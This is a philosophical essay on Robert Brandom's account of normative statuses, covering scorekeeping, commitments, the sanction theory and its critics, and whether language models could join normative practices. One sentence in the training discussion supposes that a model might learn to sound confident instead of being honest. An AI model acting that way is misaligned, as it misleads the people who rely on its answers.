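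Ben's score includes the word "discontinued" from the start because he uses his own beliefs to work out what follows from Ana's claim. He doesn't think Ana believes the fabric is discontinued, so he would have to set his own belief aside to predict what she would tell a customer who asked to order ten metres. But he needs that belief to work out whether the customer will get the fabric. A scorekeeper therefore needs to track both what others would acknowledge and what he thinks their claims actually commit them to. These differed in the example of the copper coin.

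### Binding oneself and being held to it

This account of what scorekeepers do doesn't yet explain why other people's scores should have any authority over Ana. Brandom's answer starts from an idea he credits to Kant, that thinkers differ from other creatures in being responsible for what they judge and do. Descartes had asked how well people grasp their ideas, for instance whether the ideas are clear, but Kant asked how ideas bind people, since anyone who applies a concept makes herself subject to assessment by a rule.

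Kant also thought, following Rousseau, that legitimate authority differs from mere force because the person subject to it has endorsed it. Brandom (1999), in *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism*, calls this the autonomy thesis, which holds that people are, strictly speaking, bound only by rules they have acknowledged as binding. But a person who binds herself also seems able to release herself. Suppose a man resolves to run every day and then decides one day that walking counts as running. If his own verdict settles whether he kept his resolution, he has not broken it, but it never bound him to anything.

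Brandom solves this by separating whether someone is committed from what she is committed to. Whether she commits herself is up to her, but what the commitment involves must not be. He finds in Hegel the idea that other people make the content independent of her: "I commit myself, but then they hold me to it." In one of his examples, a speaker is free not to say "That metal is molybdenum", but once she has said it, she cannot decide that her claim is compatible with the metal's melting in a kitchen oven, since molybdenum melts at about 2,620 °C. Similarly, someone who has promised a lift to the airport cannot decide that stopping at the nearest bus stop fulfils the promise.

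The people who hold a speaker to her claim also have limited authority. They cannot commit her to a claim she never made, and they are as bound by its meaning as she is. Brandom compares this to the division between legislators and judges. A judge holds people to a statute he did not write, and he can misread it.

This works only if the speaker and the others recognise one another. Brandom illustrates this with chess. A player is free to choose whom she recognises as a good player, whether anyone who makes legal moves or only grandmasters. But to be a good player by her own standard, she must be recognised in turn by the people she has recognised, which she does not control. The higher she sets the standard, the harder it is to meet. Brandom holds that people acquire the general standing to make commitments in the same way, and that by recognising one another they form a community and become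 its members at the same time. The chess example does not settle whether a machine could acquire that standing.

The recruit fits this picture badly. The man who says "molybdenum" at least knows that he is making a claim, whereas the recruit thought he was getting a free drink. In the 1999 essay, Brandom writes that a commitment exists only if its owner has acknowledged one and others attribute it to him, but the recruit had acknowledged nothing. Perhaps he had accepted his country's customs in general, including the one about shillings, but that is weak consent. The shilling seems to show how others can hold someone to more than he meant, but it seems a poor example of autonomy. Ordinary assertions and promises illustrate both halves of the theory.

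Refused recognition is a harder case. Under English common law in 1800, a married woman generally could not bind herself by contract. If she borrowed five pounds in her own name and promised to repay it, the courts did not recognise a debt. Her neighbours may well have recognised one. In that case she was committed among them but not in court, which is roughly what Brandom's theory predicts. But most people now would add that the courts were wrong, which implies that she was owed recognition before she got it. It is not obvious how recognition could have created that status. Brandom can say that people today, keeping their own score, attribute to her an authority that the judges denied her. But the judges kept score too, so he also needs to explain what makes one score correct.

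### When everyone is wrong

Statuses vary in how far they can differ from what people take them to be. If everyone in eighteenth-century Britain, including officers and magistrates, had taken the shilling to be a gift, it would have been a gift, since it is hard to see how they could all have been wrong.

They could all be wrong about a debt. Suppose the contract for the $10,000 loan adds interest at 0.5% a month, compounded. After a year the borrower owes 10,000 × 1.005¹², or $10,616.78. If the bank, the borrower and her accountant all multiply 0.5% by twelve and agree on $10,600, they are all out by $16.78. People's attitudes made the contract binding, but they do not also decide what the arithmetic comes to. (A court could give a final judgment for $10,600, but that would change the debt and not show that the first calculation had been right.)

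On Brandom's view, someone who makes a claim about nature can take on a commitment that nobody at the time would attribute to them. For example, people called coins copper long before anyone could measure a melting point accurately, and on his view they thereby committed themselves to the coins' melting at 1085 °C.

This seems hard to reconcile with a theory in which attitudes create statuses, and harder still when Brandom adds that people negotiate the content of a commitment. He rejects the idea, which he finds in Kant and in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that people first fix what their concepts mean and then apply them. In his view, every application develops the concept a little. If Ana and Ben argue over whether a coral swatch is red, the way they settle it helps to determine what the next person commits herself to by saying "red". This may seem to imply that whatever a community settles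 on is right.

Brandom resists that conclusion by denying that the community has a point of view of its own. He holds that only individuals keep score. Each scorekeeper distinguishes between what a person takes to follow from her claim and what really follows, as Ben did with "discontinued" when keeping score for Ana. Ben can draw the same distinction for everyone else in the shop, and for himself last week. Brandom's account of objectivity is perspectival in that scorekeepers share the practice of distinguishing what is correct from what people take to be correct, but need not agree on where the line falls. Nobody, including the majority, has the privilege of drawing it for everyone.

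A second argument, in *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, uses incompatibility. Consider these two claims:

1. The swatch is red.
2. I am entitled to claim that the swatch is red.

Ana will presumably be willing to assert the second claim whenever she is willing to assert the first. If meaning were only a matter of when it is proper to say something, the two claims would be hard to tell apart. But "The swatch is orange" is incompatible with the first and compatible with the second, because someone with good evidence can be mistaken. The same is true if the second claim is replaced with "Everyone is committed to the swatch's being red," since everyone could think that an orange swatch is red. So the rules that people follow in keeping score already allow for everyone to be wrong.

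The argument shows that a community of scorekeepers can mean something by "we might all be mistaken". It is less clear whether it shows what would make them mistaken. Two standards for "red" could agree on every swatch that anyone in the town has discussed, but differ over one that the whole town calls red. The town would be right about that swatch by only one of the standards. Each person's score includes a distinction between what is correct and what is taken to be correct, but the scores are consistent with both standards, just as past sums are consistent with both plus and quus.

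Brandom would probably say that nobody can ask which standard is the real one from outside every score. Anyone who asks is already using "red" with commitments of her own, so for her the question is simply whether the swatch is red. That is a reasonable reply to someone who demands a view from nowhere, but it also makes the account more modest than it first appeared. The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas doubted that the account of objectivity finally succeeded, and Brandom called this scepticism "understandable" in his published reply, *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*.

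Brandom's later work on Hegel gives the world a larger part in determining commitments. An object cannot be red and green all over, and a person ought not to be committed to its being both. Brandom treats this impossibility and this obligation as two forms of one relation, incompatibility. If so, the coin itself helps determine what someone who calls it copper is committed to, which makes the gap between status and attitude easier to understand. But then recognition creates only part of a commitment. It explains why the speaker is answerable for a claim at all, but only part of what she is answerable for. Premise 2 is defensible on that narrower reading, which is all the rest of the argument requires.

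### Commitments without permission

All of this relies on the words "commitment" and "entitlement", and Laurier (2009) argues in *Making "Reasons" Explicit* that Brandom has not explained them clearly enough. Brandom says that they correspond to the traditional notions of obligation and permission. Each of those notions can be defined in terms of the other, since someone is obliged to do A if and only if she is not permitted not to do it. Obligation is also generally taken to imply permission, so someone who is obliged to file a tax return is permitted to file one.

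The analogy fails because someone can have a commitment without being entitled to it. After Ben's challenge, Ana is, on Ben's score, committed to the swatch's being red but not entitled to that commitment. Scorekeeping depends on this combination being possible, because otherwise no one could make a claim they cannot back up. Entitlement is also more than permission. Laurier points out that being entitled to something seems to require a reason for it, whereas people are permitted to do many things they have no reason to do.

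Brandom also suggests that we could define being committed to doing something as not being entitled not to do it. Suppose Ben has promised to drive Ana to the airport at eight and promised his manager to open the shop at eight. He is committed to driving and, in effect, to not driving. By this definition, his promise to Ana means that he is not entitled to stay and open the shop, and his promise to his manager means that he is not entitled to drive Ana. Yet he may well be entitled to keep one of the two promises, and Laurier notes that Brandom allows for this.

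The same trouble affects incompatibility. If commitment to a claim were enough to remove entitlement to any incompatible claim, anyone who contradicted herself would lose entitlement to both claims, even if she had excellent evidence for one and had blurted out the other. Laurier proposes that a claim removes entitlement to incompatible claims only when the speaker is entitled to it as well as committed to it. He also distinguishes having some reason for a claim from having sufficient reason, all things considered. Someone who knows that a match is dry has a reason to think it will light when struck, but if she also knows that it is extremely cold, she has a reason to think it won't. She has some entitlement to each conclusion, but she is not entitled, all things considered, to say that the match will light.

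Laurier's deeper doubt is whether commitment is normative at all. A person who is committed to the sky's being red is thereby committed to its not being blue. She can't fail to have this second commitment, so she can't get it right or wrong. But she can fail to acknowledge it, and then she is being irrational. Laurier concludes that the "ought" connects acts of acknowledging commitments, not the commitments themselves. He proposes that acknowledging p rationally requires acknowledging q if and only if nobody could be committed and fully entitled to p without being fully entitled to q. One could then take this relation of requiring as basic and use it to explain the inferences between claims.

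The repair conflicts with Brandom's hope of explaining intentional thought and action by appeal to normative statuses. Acknowledging a commitment is itself something people do intentionally, so if acts of acknowledging come before those statuses, his explanation assumes what it is meant to explain.

A simpler answer is to give up the analogy and keep commitment. Someone committed to a claim is obliged to do certain things, chiefly to defend the claim or withdraw it when someone raises a fair challenge, but is not obliged to make the claim. As with ordinary obligations, whatever this one requires is also permitted. When Ben mentions the lamp, Ana is obliged to answer him or back down, and she is permitted to do so. She lacks entitlement to the claim, which is different from permission to defend it. On this reading, Laurier is right that commitment is not the same as obligation, but commitment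 still affects what people ought to do, and that is enough to make it a normative status.

The choice between these answers matters for premise 2. Laurier's requirements concern how one person's acknowledgements fit together, so someone alone on an island could violate them by calling a berry red and denying that it was coloured. But the duty to defend or withdraw a claim is owed to a challenger. Brandom could reply that even the islander needs other people, because she doesn't decide what "red" requires her to accept, and somebody else must at least be in a position to tell her that she has it wrong.

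## Whether normative attitudes can be reduced to dispositions to punish

When someone tells the islander that she has misused "red", he treats her as having done something incorrect. Premise 3 is that treating people in this way can itself be correct or incorrect, so it is not another regularity of behaviour. Opponents of the premise propose that to treat an act as incorrect is simply to be disposed to sanction it, where a sanction is a response that rewards or penalises behaviour, such as a frown or a fine. If they are right, a philosopher could define attitudes in terms of sanctions, and commitments in terms of attitudes, without using words like "ought".

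### The hut and the leaf

In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom tests the sanction theory on an imaginary community with a hut that people may enter only if they show a leaf from a certain kind of tree. When someone goes in without the leaf, the others beat him with sticks. A visiting scientist could describe all this without normative words, by noting who went in, what they carried and who hit them afterwards. According to the theory, she would also have described a normative attitude, because treating entry without the leaf as incorrect is just being ready to hit people who do it.

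The sanction theory improves on simple regularism. Suppose seven out of ten visitors forget the leaf, and the villagers beat all seven. Most visitors then enter without a leaf, so a regularist who looks only at how people enter must say that the seven did nothing wrong. The sanction theorist looks at the beatings and concludes that the villagers treat leafless entry as incorrect, which seems right.

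Brandom himself builds on this theory. According to Hattiangadi, Brandom explains statuses by people's attributions of status, those attributions by practical attitudes, and the attitudes by dispositions to sanction. But he offers the last step only "to begin with", and it needs more work.

A readiness to impose a burden on people who do something is not enough to count as treating what they do as wrong. Suppose a second village takes a basket of yams from anyone who enters its hut without a leaf. The basket could be a fine or an entrance fee. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point that taxes and fines both take money from people who do a certain thing, but only a fine implies that they shouldn't have done it. A sanction theorist can look for other behaviour that separates the two. Perhaps villagers who regard the yams as a fine also scowl, and get harsher with a man who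 comes every day, while villagers who charge a fee are pleased to see him again. This reply is reasonable, but the theory now has to cover a range of responses, as well as the villager who sees the chief go in without a leaf, thinks it wrong, and would never dare to punish him.

### Losing the festival

Brandom then changes the intruder's penalty from a beating to the loss of the right to attend the weekly festival. A beating can be described in purely physical terms, but losing a right is a change in what the intruder may do, and so a change of status. He loses the right even if he would have stayed at home that week anyway. So anyone who explains the villagers' attitude by citing this sanction is using a normative notion.

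Someone who wanted to avoid the normative notion could ask what happens if the intruder goes to the festival despite being barred. If the villagers beat him there, they have only delayed the beating. Treating leafless entry as incorrect would then be a disposition to beat anyone who enters without a leaf and later attends the festival. But perhaps he instead loses the right to speak at the village council, and if he speaks there anyway, nobody has to keep promises made to him. Brandom's point is that in some practices, breaking one norm might only ever change what other norms allow, so the chain of penalties need not end in a beating.

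It is easier to eliminate a word for a status than the norms behind it. In *Inferentialism*, the Czech philosopher Jaroslav Peregrin (2014) discusses an example from the Danish jurist Alf Ross, who invented a tribe with the word "tû-tû". Anyone who eats the chief's food becomes tû-tû, and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification ceremony. Ross pointed out that the tribe could drop the word and say directly that whoever eats the chief's food must undergo the ceremony. He thought "ownership" was a convenience of the same kind. If there are five ways to become tû-tû and six things that must then happen, the tribe needs 5 + 6 = 11 rules with the word and 5 × 6 = 30 without it, and all 30 still contain "must".

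A reductionist can try to remove the "must" as well. The villagers presumably do something when the intruder arrives at the festival, even if they only go quiet and turn their backs. David Lewis showed how to define a group of connected terms all at once, so the fact that each status leads to another does not by itself prevent a reduction. The reductionist can say, without using any normative words, that entering the hut without a leaf puts a man in some condition that leads the villagers to turn him away from the festival, ignore him at the council and so on.

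Reducing normative attitudes to dispositions to punish makes it hard to account for mistakes. Suppose the man at the festival gate fails to recognise the intruder and waves him through. The intruder still has no right to be there, and the gatekeeper has made a mistake. To allow for this, the reductionist must say either that the condition leads villagers to turn a man away when they respond as they should, which is a normative claim, or that it usually leads them to do so, which describes a regularity in how they punish.

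### What the beating was for

A regularity in sanctioning raises the same problem as a regularity in adding, since many rules fit it. Suppose the villagers have beaten eleven people who came with no leaf and none of the forty who came with a fresh one. Then a woman arrives with a dry, brown leaf. "Bring a leaf" and "bring a fresh leaf" both fit every beating so far. The villagers' dispositions may determine whether they would beat her, but whether they would be right to is a separate question. That would not matter if something other than their attitudes determined whether dry leaves are allowed, but on this account their attitudes create the rule.

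Hattiangadi makes the objection using two members of a community that does not yet have concepts. John points at something and says "that's red", and Emma thereby becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others. Later she punishes him. She may have attributed to him a commitment to say "that's not blue" or one to say "that's not grue", and the punishment is consistent with either. Her thinking "not blue" cannot settle which, because Brandom wants practices like hers to explain how anyone comes to have thoughts with content. If he let her have such thoughts from the start, someone could ask what makes it correct for her to apply "blue" as she does. Citing a rule she has grasped leads to a regress, because applying that rule correctly requires a further rule.

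Sanction theorists could bring in more people. If the villagers also beat anyone who beats the wrong visitor, then a beating can be mistaken, and the mistake shows up in behaviour. But in a village of forty people, the chain of punishers who punish punishers has to stop somewhere or go round in a circle. The last sanctions, or the circle as a whole, will again fit more than one rule. Brandom makes the same complaint about theories of this kind, and says that no single regularity is the one that a set of "responses to responses" reinforces. (Scientific definitions of norms by sanctioning add conditions that this simple version lacks.)

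A defender of the reduction could say that an act is incorrect if it would be correct to punish someone for it. That handles the cases of the gatekeeper, the dry leaf and the drunk guard who hits his brother-in-law, but it explains the correctness of acts by the correctness of punishments.

The reduction faces a dilemma, because dispositions alone yield only regularity, and adding anything more assumes norms from the start. Kiesselbach's *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status* treats this as the standard objection to Brandom and traces it to Gideon Rosen's article *Who Makes the Rules around Here?* (1997).

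Rosen also doubted that taking something to be correct could come first and make it correct. Hattiangadi, who reports his argument, grants that something similar happens with money. Pieces of paper are money because people take them to be money, and nobody finds this paradoxical. But an account of money can appeal to people's thoughts, such as the belief that shopkeepers will accept the paper tomorrow. Brandom cannot appeal to thoughts, because he wants to explain their content. The objection is serious for his whole theory of language but less serious for debts and promises, since an account of debt could assume that people can already think about one another and still be informative.

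### Norms all the way down

Brandom accepts the second side of the dilemma. He says that he does not try to replace normative vocabulary with any other kind, and that it is "norms all the way down". He explains statuses by attitudes, but these are attitudes that people can adopt correctly or incorrectly.

An explanation of something normative can be useful even if it uses normative terms. A chess manual can teach a reader what a bishop is by describing where it may move, but it can't teach her what "may" means, because it relies on that word throughout. Whether Brandom's account is circular in a damaging way therefore depends on what he wants it to explain.

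Sebastian Rödl argued that no concepts can meet both of the demands Brandom places on his normative concepts. In the passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reading Brandom on Making It Explicit*, Rödl says these concepts must be independent of concepts for thought and intention, because Brandom uses norms to explain thought, and must also be irreducible to non-normative concepts. The hut example shows why one might agree with Rödl. To see the blow as a punishment and not just an outburst of temper, an observer has to suppose that the guard hit the man for coming in without a leaf. This seems to credit the guard with a thought about the leaf, without which the blow would not be a punishment. Brandom replied that he was making explicit what is implicit in such practices, not offering a reductive explanation. This answers the charge that he failed to reduce norms, but it does not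 show that one can find norms in the guard's behaviour before attributing thoughts to him.

Brandom's fuller answer gives a role to an interpreter, who describes the community from outside. The interpreter takes the villagers to be treating one another as bound, and so describes them in normative words that they may not have themselves. Under such an interpretation, Brandom writes, the content of their states is "the product of their own activity, not that of the theorist". He adds that interpreting strangers is not fundamentally different from keeping score on one's neighbours. The scientist who concludes that the man had no right to enter the hut is making, from outside, the same kind of assessment the villagers make when they turn him away from the festival.

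Hattiangadi thinks this makes sense for an anthropologist, who has to rely on some of her own standards because the villagers' movements alone fit too many rules. But Brandom also wants the account to cover creatures without language. In his 1997 replies, he confirmed that he believed in norms among "proto-hominids", who could treat one another's performances as incorrect by beating each other with sticks. If these creatures enforce one rule rather than another only because a modern interpreter says so, then the implicit practice depends on an explicit one, which reverses the order Brandom wanted.

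Brandom can reply that people need their own words to describe anything, including things that existed before words. Geologists need the word "granite" to describe a rock that existed long before they did. The comparison helps him only if something about the proto-hominids makes one interpretation better than another. Suppose two interpreters agree about every blow but disagree about which rule it enforced. Brandom would have to say what one of them has missed. If he points to further behaviour, the sanction theorist will ask why that behaviour is not enough by itself to determine the rule.

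Hattiangadi considers two other replies Brandom could make. He could suppose that proto-hominids can detect normative statuses, as they can detect ripe fruit. But then the statuses would have to exist before anyone's attitudes, and he holds that people make them. Or he could take norms as basic and decline to explain them. She finds this more principled in the philosopher John McDowell, who argues that the regress begins only if one pictures a thought as inert until someone interprets it. Brandom has no such argument, and declining to explain norms would abandon his stated aim of meeting Wittgenstein's conditions.

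Brandom's defenders try to keep more of the explanation. Kiesselbach accepts that practical attitudes are dispositions and that one can describe them without normative words, but he argues that they can still help to make themselves appropriate or inappropriate. For example, a guard's past beatings are part of the practice by which the villagers later judge that he was wrong to hit the woman who had the dry leaf. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, gives a reading of Brandom that avoids both reductionism and circularity and needs both the agent's point of view and the observer's. He says that this requires correcting Brandom's description of his own project. Both readings seem to me more defensible than the claim that sanctions alone could have produced the first norms.

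### Where the first norms came from

Gibbard (1996), in *Thought, norms, and discursive practice*, liked Brandom's general approach but was not convinced that norms have to be social. He asked about orangutans, and about a Robinson Crusoe figure whose successive selves assess one another. Suppose a castaway who cuts a notch in a post each day notices on Friday that he cut two on Tuesday, and fills one in. He has treated his earlier act as incorrect, though nobody else is there to sanction him.

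According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brandom replies that if a creature can take up different perspectives on its own earlier and later stages, the relation between those stages is itself social, because one stage attributes a commitment that another acknowledges. This keeps the claim that norms are social, but only by broadening "social" to cover a man alone on an island. It also concedes that norms don't require two people, only two perspectives, one that acknowledges a commitment and one that attributes it. Premise 2 is less secure if it needs two people.

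Brandom begins with creatures who already hold one another to norms, and he does not offer his story as an account of human evolution. Unlike Gibbard, who asks what norms require, Daniel Dennett (2010) asks in *The Evolution of Why* how practices of holding one another to norms could have developed from practices without norms.

Dennett usually approaches questions like this with the "free-floating rationale", a reason that no creature has ever represented. Some ground-nesting birds flutter about as if injured when a fox comes near, which leads it away from the chicks. Natural selection favoured birds that did this because it protected their young. The bird need not know that reason, which existed before anyone could state it. Similarly, groups that used sticks to hit members who raided the common store may have had more food left in spring. There would then have been a reason for the hitting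 long before anyone could ask for it or give it.

*Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"* (2015), a blog post, objects that free-floating rationales are redundant because they add nothing to the pattern of behaviour and make nothing more predictable. Dennett could answer that a reason may help explain a pattern without making it more predictable. A more serious problem here is that a beating can be useful without being correct. A group might hold together better if it regularly beat a harmless scapegoat. Selection would then supply a rationale for the beatings, even though the scapegoat had broken no rule.

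In his reply to Gibbard, Brandom allowed that one might try to give an evolutionary account of norms, either as Dennett does, by asking what a thing's design is good for, or as Ruth Millikan does, by asking what biological function it has. Millikan's approach at least separates what a thing is supposed to do from what it usually does. A sperm cell's function is to fertilise an egg, though almost all sperm cells fail. But functions have their own version of the problem that many rules fit the same facts. If every small dark thing that flew past a frog's ancestors was a fly, their history does not settle whether the frog's tongue is for catching flies or for catching small dark things.

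### Endorsing a rule and reporting it

Peregrin offers a different explanation of why descriptions of behaviour seem to leave norms out. He thinks that normative claims endorse norms as well as describe them. When a villager says "You need a leaf to go in there", he reports that the village has a rule and also endorses it. The visiting scientist who says "They have a rule about leaves" only reports the rule, so she can add that it is silly. A villager who said "You mustn't go in without a leaf, but there's nothing wrong with doing it" would confuse people.

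On this view, a full description of the beatings, scowls and apologies could include every fact the villager reports. But someone who gives that description has not endorsed anything, just as someone who says "She promised to pay" has not promised anything. Normative words would then be irreducible because of what people do with them, and the scientist need not have missed any fact.

Peter Geach's argument, which Brandom recounts, challenges views of this kind. English once had a verb "to macarize", meaning to call someone happy. Geach asked whether "happy" therefore describes nobody and is only a device for macarizing people. He tested this by putting the word after "if". Someone who says "If he is happy, then I am glad" has not called anyone happy, so the word must contribute to the content of her sentence. In the same way, the scientist can say "If you mustn't go in without a leaf, the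 guard was right to stop him" without endorsing the rule. Peregrin can reply that endorsement is only part of his account, and that the scientist is working out what a person who did endorse the rule would have to accept. He still needs to explain how the two parts combine in longer sentences.

Peregrin also offers an account of how normative attitudes arise in behaviour. People who follow a rule behave regularly, but they also correct those who deviate and let others correct them. He thinks of rules less as directions than as barriers that people bounce off. The rules of chess, for example, forbid most moves and leave the player to choose among the rest.

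He draws on Wilfrid Sellars, who noticed that behaviour can occur because it fits a pattern even if the creature has no idea of it. Bees dance as they do because the whole dance helped earlier colonies find food, though no bee intends it. Sellars thought a child's first words are similar. Her parents know she ought to call only red things "red", and they smile or correct her until she does. Later she begins to correct other people, and by then she has normative attitudes of her own.

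This explains how a practice passes from one generation to the next, but not how it began, since the first parents had nobody to train them. To explain its origin, Peregrin looks to evolution and the benefits of cooperation, much as Dennett does. Peregrin's research project *Inferentialism naturalized* (2020–2024) aimed to find a place for norms, meanings and reasons in the natural world. If the whole story is right, the scientist could describe every stage of it without normative words. She would go beyond description only if she joined in and said that the man was wrong to enter the hut.

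### Reduction and dependence

Peregrin's position combines a claim about whether commitments can be reduced with a claim about whether they depend on physical and social facts. The two are easy to confuse. Reducing commitments means defining them in non-normative terms. If commitments depend on physical and social facts, or "supervene" on them, then what people owe cannot differ unless some of those facts differ too. Suppose two villages match in every physical and social fact, including every blow, memory and past event. If a man has lost his right to attend the festival in one village, his double must have lost it in the other, since nothing could explain why only one of them had.

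One thing can depend on another without being definable in terms of it. Peregrin points out that a piece of wood, or of any other material, becomes a rook when the rules of chess govern it. A bottle top or a few pixels on a screen can also be a rook. No description of size or material covers every rook, yet nobody thinks that rooks contain a special ingredient. Debts vary as widely, since people have recorded them on clay tablets, on notched sticks and sometimes only in memory.

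Frank Jackson has argued that if normative facts depend on physical and social facts, they can be reduced to them. In principle, one could describe every possible physical and social situation in which someone owes money, and join the descriptions with "or". The result would contain no normative words but would be true of all debtors and nobody else. Jackson concludes that it picks out the same property as the normative word. But the list might be infinite, and a person would need to know what owing is to decide which situations belonged on it. So even if Jackson is right about properties, his list couldn't explain what a debt is to someone who didn't already know.

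Brandom himself accepts that statuses depend on attitudes. In *Making It Explicit* he holds that they supervene on attitudes, and the responsibility that he thinks sets thinkers apart does not require any special mental stuff. In *Genealogy and Magnanimity*, he describes attitudes as the means by which norms "make things happen in the causal order". A village's rule that visitors must bring a leaf has effects only through people such as the guard, who moves his stick because he takes a visitor to have broken the rule. If the village had required a feather instead, he would have stopped people who brought leaves. Brandom contrasts this account with the view that there are only attitudes and no norms that could make them correct or incorrect.

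Premise 3 is therefore strong against the simple sanction theory, which cannot distinguish a mistaken beating from a deserved one without using a normative word. It is weaker against dispositional theories in general, because the failure of one definition does not prove that all others will fail. Even if normative vocabulary is irreducible, the villagers are still physical creatures who learned the rule about the leaf from other people's reactions.

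## The reply that a pattern-tracker can implement norms it cannot define

The guard at the hut enforces a rule about leaves, although he could not say what makes an act incorrect without using a word like "incorrect". If premises 1 to 3 are true, nobody else could either. People implement norms that they cannot define in non-normative terms, so the lack of such a definition cannot be what prevents machines from doing the same. To exclude machines, the argument needs premise 4, that a pattern-tracking system responds to regularities alone, and the assumption that no such system could take part in a normative practice.

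### Neurons and weights

One argument for premise 4 is that an engineer can describe everything that happens inside a language model in terms of weights, multiplications and probabilities, without mentioning any obligation.

According to the parity argument, the same is true of a borrower's brain. A neuroscientist could list every neuron and every signal between them without mentioning the $10,000, and the borrower would still owe it. If the lack of norms in a description of the mechanism ruled out commitments, it would rule them out for people too.

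The phrase "responds to regularities alone" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that someone could describe how the system works without using normative words. That is true of both language models and people, so it cannot support conclusion 5. Or it may mean that the system cannot respond to commitments, only to the regularities that accompany them. The engineer's description does not establish this stronger claim. Each of the borrower's neurons responds only to chemical and electrical signals, but through them she responds to the bank's letter as a reminder of a debt.

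Brandom has reason to accept the parity argument, since he does not think thinkers are made of anything special. Describing Kant's view to Marshall, he called the difference between thinkers and clever predators "not ontological, but deontological", meaning that it lies in what thinkers are answerable for. He also allows that statuses depend on facts that do not define them.

However, the parity argument applies just as well to a thermostat. It removes one reason for excluding machines without giving any reason to include them.

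Critics can answer that a mechanism, unlike a person, does not belong to a practice. Fenoglio takes from Brandom the idea that the basic unit of language is a move, such as giving a reason or holding another person to what she said, rather than the word or sentence used to make it. On this view, a mechanism does not make a move merely by producing sentences.

This answer makes an important point, but it compares a person with a mechanism. Brains don't belong to practices either. The bank lent the money to the woman, not to her brain. The network corresponds to her brain, and the larger system that contains it, such as a chatbot or a program that orders goods for a company, corresponds to the woman. This comparison doesn't settle whether any such system belongs to a practice.

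The answer also gives up premise 4. English law began to let married women bind themselves by contract without any change in their neurons. If membership can change while the mechanism stays the same, the mechanism alone does not determine who is a member. The mechanism still matters indirectly, because participants have to be able to do certain things, such as notice a challenge and either answer it or back down. If a court declared a boulder a party to a contract, someone else would have to answer challenges on its behalf.

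### Patterns that exist because of norms

Wilfrid Sellars's account of how children learn to speak helps explain how a learner could acquire such abilities without first understanding any norms. He called behaviour "pattern-governed" if it fits a pattern because something has reinforced tendencies to fit it and weakened tendencies to depart from it, as natural selection did for bees and parents do for children.

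Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, describes how a child's parents reason. They think the child ought to behave in a certain way, and conclude that they ought to do whatever is likely to bring this about. The second "ought" is an ought-to-do, which applies to someone who can act on it. The first is an ought-to-be, which concerns how things should stand. For example, people ought to feel sorrow for the bereaved, although nobody can simply decide to feel it. Similarly, a child who sees a tomato and says "This is red" has not chosen to take it to be red. She conforms to an ought-to-be because her parents acted on an ought-to-do.

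This makes the contrast in premise 4 less clear. The child's use of "red" is regular because her parents had a norm in mind, so the norm helps explain what she says even before she grasps it. A scientist who recorded only when she said "red" could describe the regularity accurately without knowing why it was there.

Pretraining a language model partly fits this account. Many patterns in the training text exist because teachers corrected spelling and editors cut contradictions. But the writers were not trying to teach a model, and a model that learned to repeat their mistake about discounts six times in ten would not satisfy a parent. A model in pretraining is more like a child who overhears adults but whom nobody corrects.

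Sellars thought that the rules of language are mainly constraints. Speakers must avoid combinations such as "It is raining and it is not raining". A model can learn constraints from text that contains no corrections, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. When pretraining raises the probability of what people wrote, it lowers the probability of what they avoided writing. Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* that next-token prediction is a method of acquiring a language and implies nothing about how a system will use that language afterwards.

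The later stages of training come much closer to what Sellars describes. Developers decide that answers ought to be honest, for example, and then ask people to rank answers so that an algorithm can adjust the weights. If the rankers prefer confident answers, the model may learn to sound confident instead of being honest. But parents can also teach the wrong pattern, as a colour-blind father might when he teaches his child the word "red", and the child has still been taught.

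*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* attributes to the philosopher Reto Gubelmann the view that training on feedback brings models into some norm-governed practices. It objects that a model adjusts its parameters by "mechanistic optimisation", without reflectively endorsing or rejecting anything. That is true, but Sellars's toddler doesn't reflectively endorse anything either. The objection is stronger against the claim that models are full members of a linguistic community, because Sellars reserved full membership for speakers who can think about language and criticise how they and others use it. Models do produce criticism, and developers use some models to grade other models' answers, but a critic could say that this grading is only more trained behaviour.

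Sellars thought that even adults' inferences remain pattern-governed, so for him trained behaviour can still count as inference. In his example, Jones says, "All men are mortal. So, no non-mortals are men." Smith reasons that he is entitled to the first claim, that this entitles him to the second, and that he may therefore state both. Only Jones infers one claim from the other, because Smith is reasoning about what he may say. If every inference needed reasoning like Smith's, the inferences in that reasoning would need it too, and so on without end. So a system that draws conclusions without consulting a rule about entitlement may be doing what Jones does.

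A text-only model also lacks two kinds of transition that Sellars held every language needs: "entry transitions", such as saying "This is red" in response to a red object, and "departure transitions", such as saying "I will now raise my hand" and then raising it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) concludes that text-only models may fit hyper-inferentialism, the view that relations among sentences are enough for meaning, but not Brandom's "strong" inferentialism, which also counts the perceptual circumstances in which people use words. It allows that models that process images could fit Brandom's version. A model connected to a camera and a robot arm would have both kinds of transition, so lacking them is a limitation of certain models, not of pattern-tracking in general.

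### Building language out of simpler abilities

Brandom's own doubts about artificial intelligence do not depend on premise 4. In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), he asks whether an algorithm could build the ability to use language from abilities that don't require it. He gave Marshall the example of long division. Someone who can multiply and subtract can also divide, if she can also follow a list of steps and jump to a different step depending on a yes-or-no test. To divide 97 by 12, she can multiply 12 by 1, 2, 3 and so on until the product exceeds 97, go back to 8, and subtract 96 from 97 to get a remainder of 1. Brandom distinguishes his question from the older project of writing explicit rules for everything people know how to do.

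Schaefer (2011), in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments*, explains why Brandom thought the construction would fail. Language users have to make assertions and draw inferences, but most inferences hold only if nothing interferes, and almost any belief could matter to almost any inference. For example, a dry match will light when someone strikes it, but not in a strong electromagnetic field. A Faraday cage would block the field, but the match still wouldn't light without oxygen.

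Language makes this worse because it lets people invent properties without limit. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When he switches it on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, but this doesn't affect whether his floor will hold him. So language users must be able to ignore nearly everything they could consider. Brandom argued that only a language user can do this, because "one cannot ignore what one cannot attend to", and nobody could attend to fridgeons without language. If so, building language requires an ability that only language users have.

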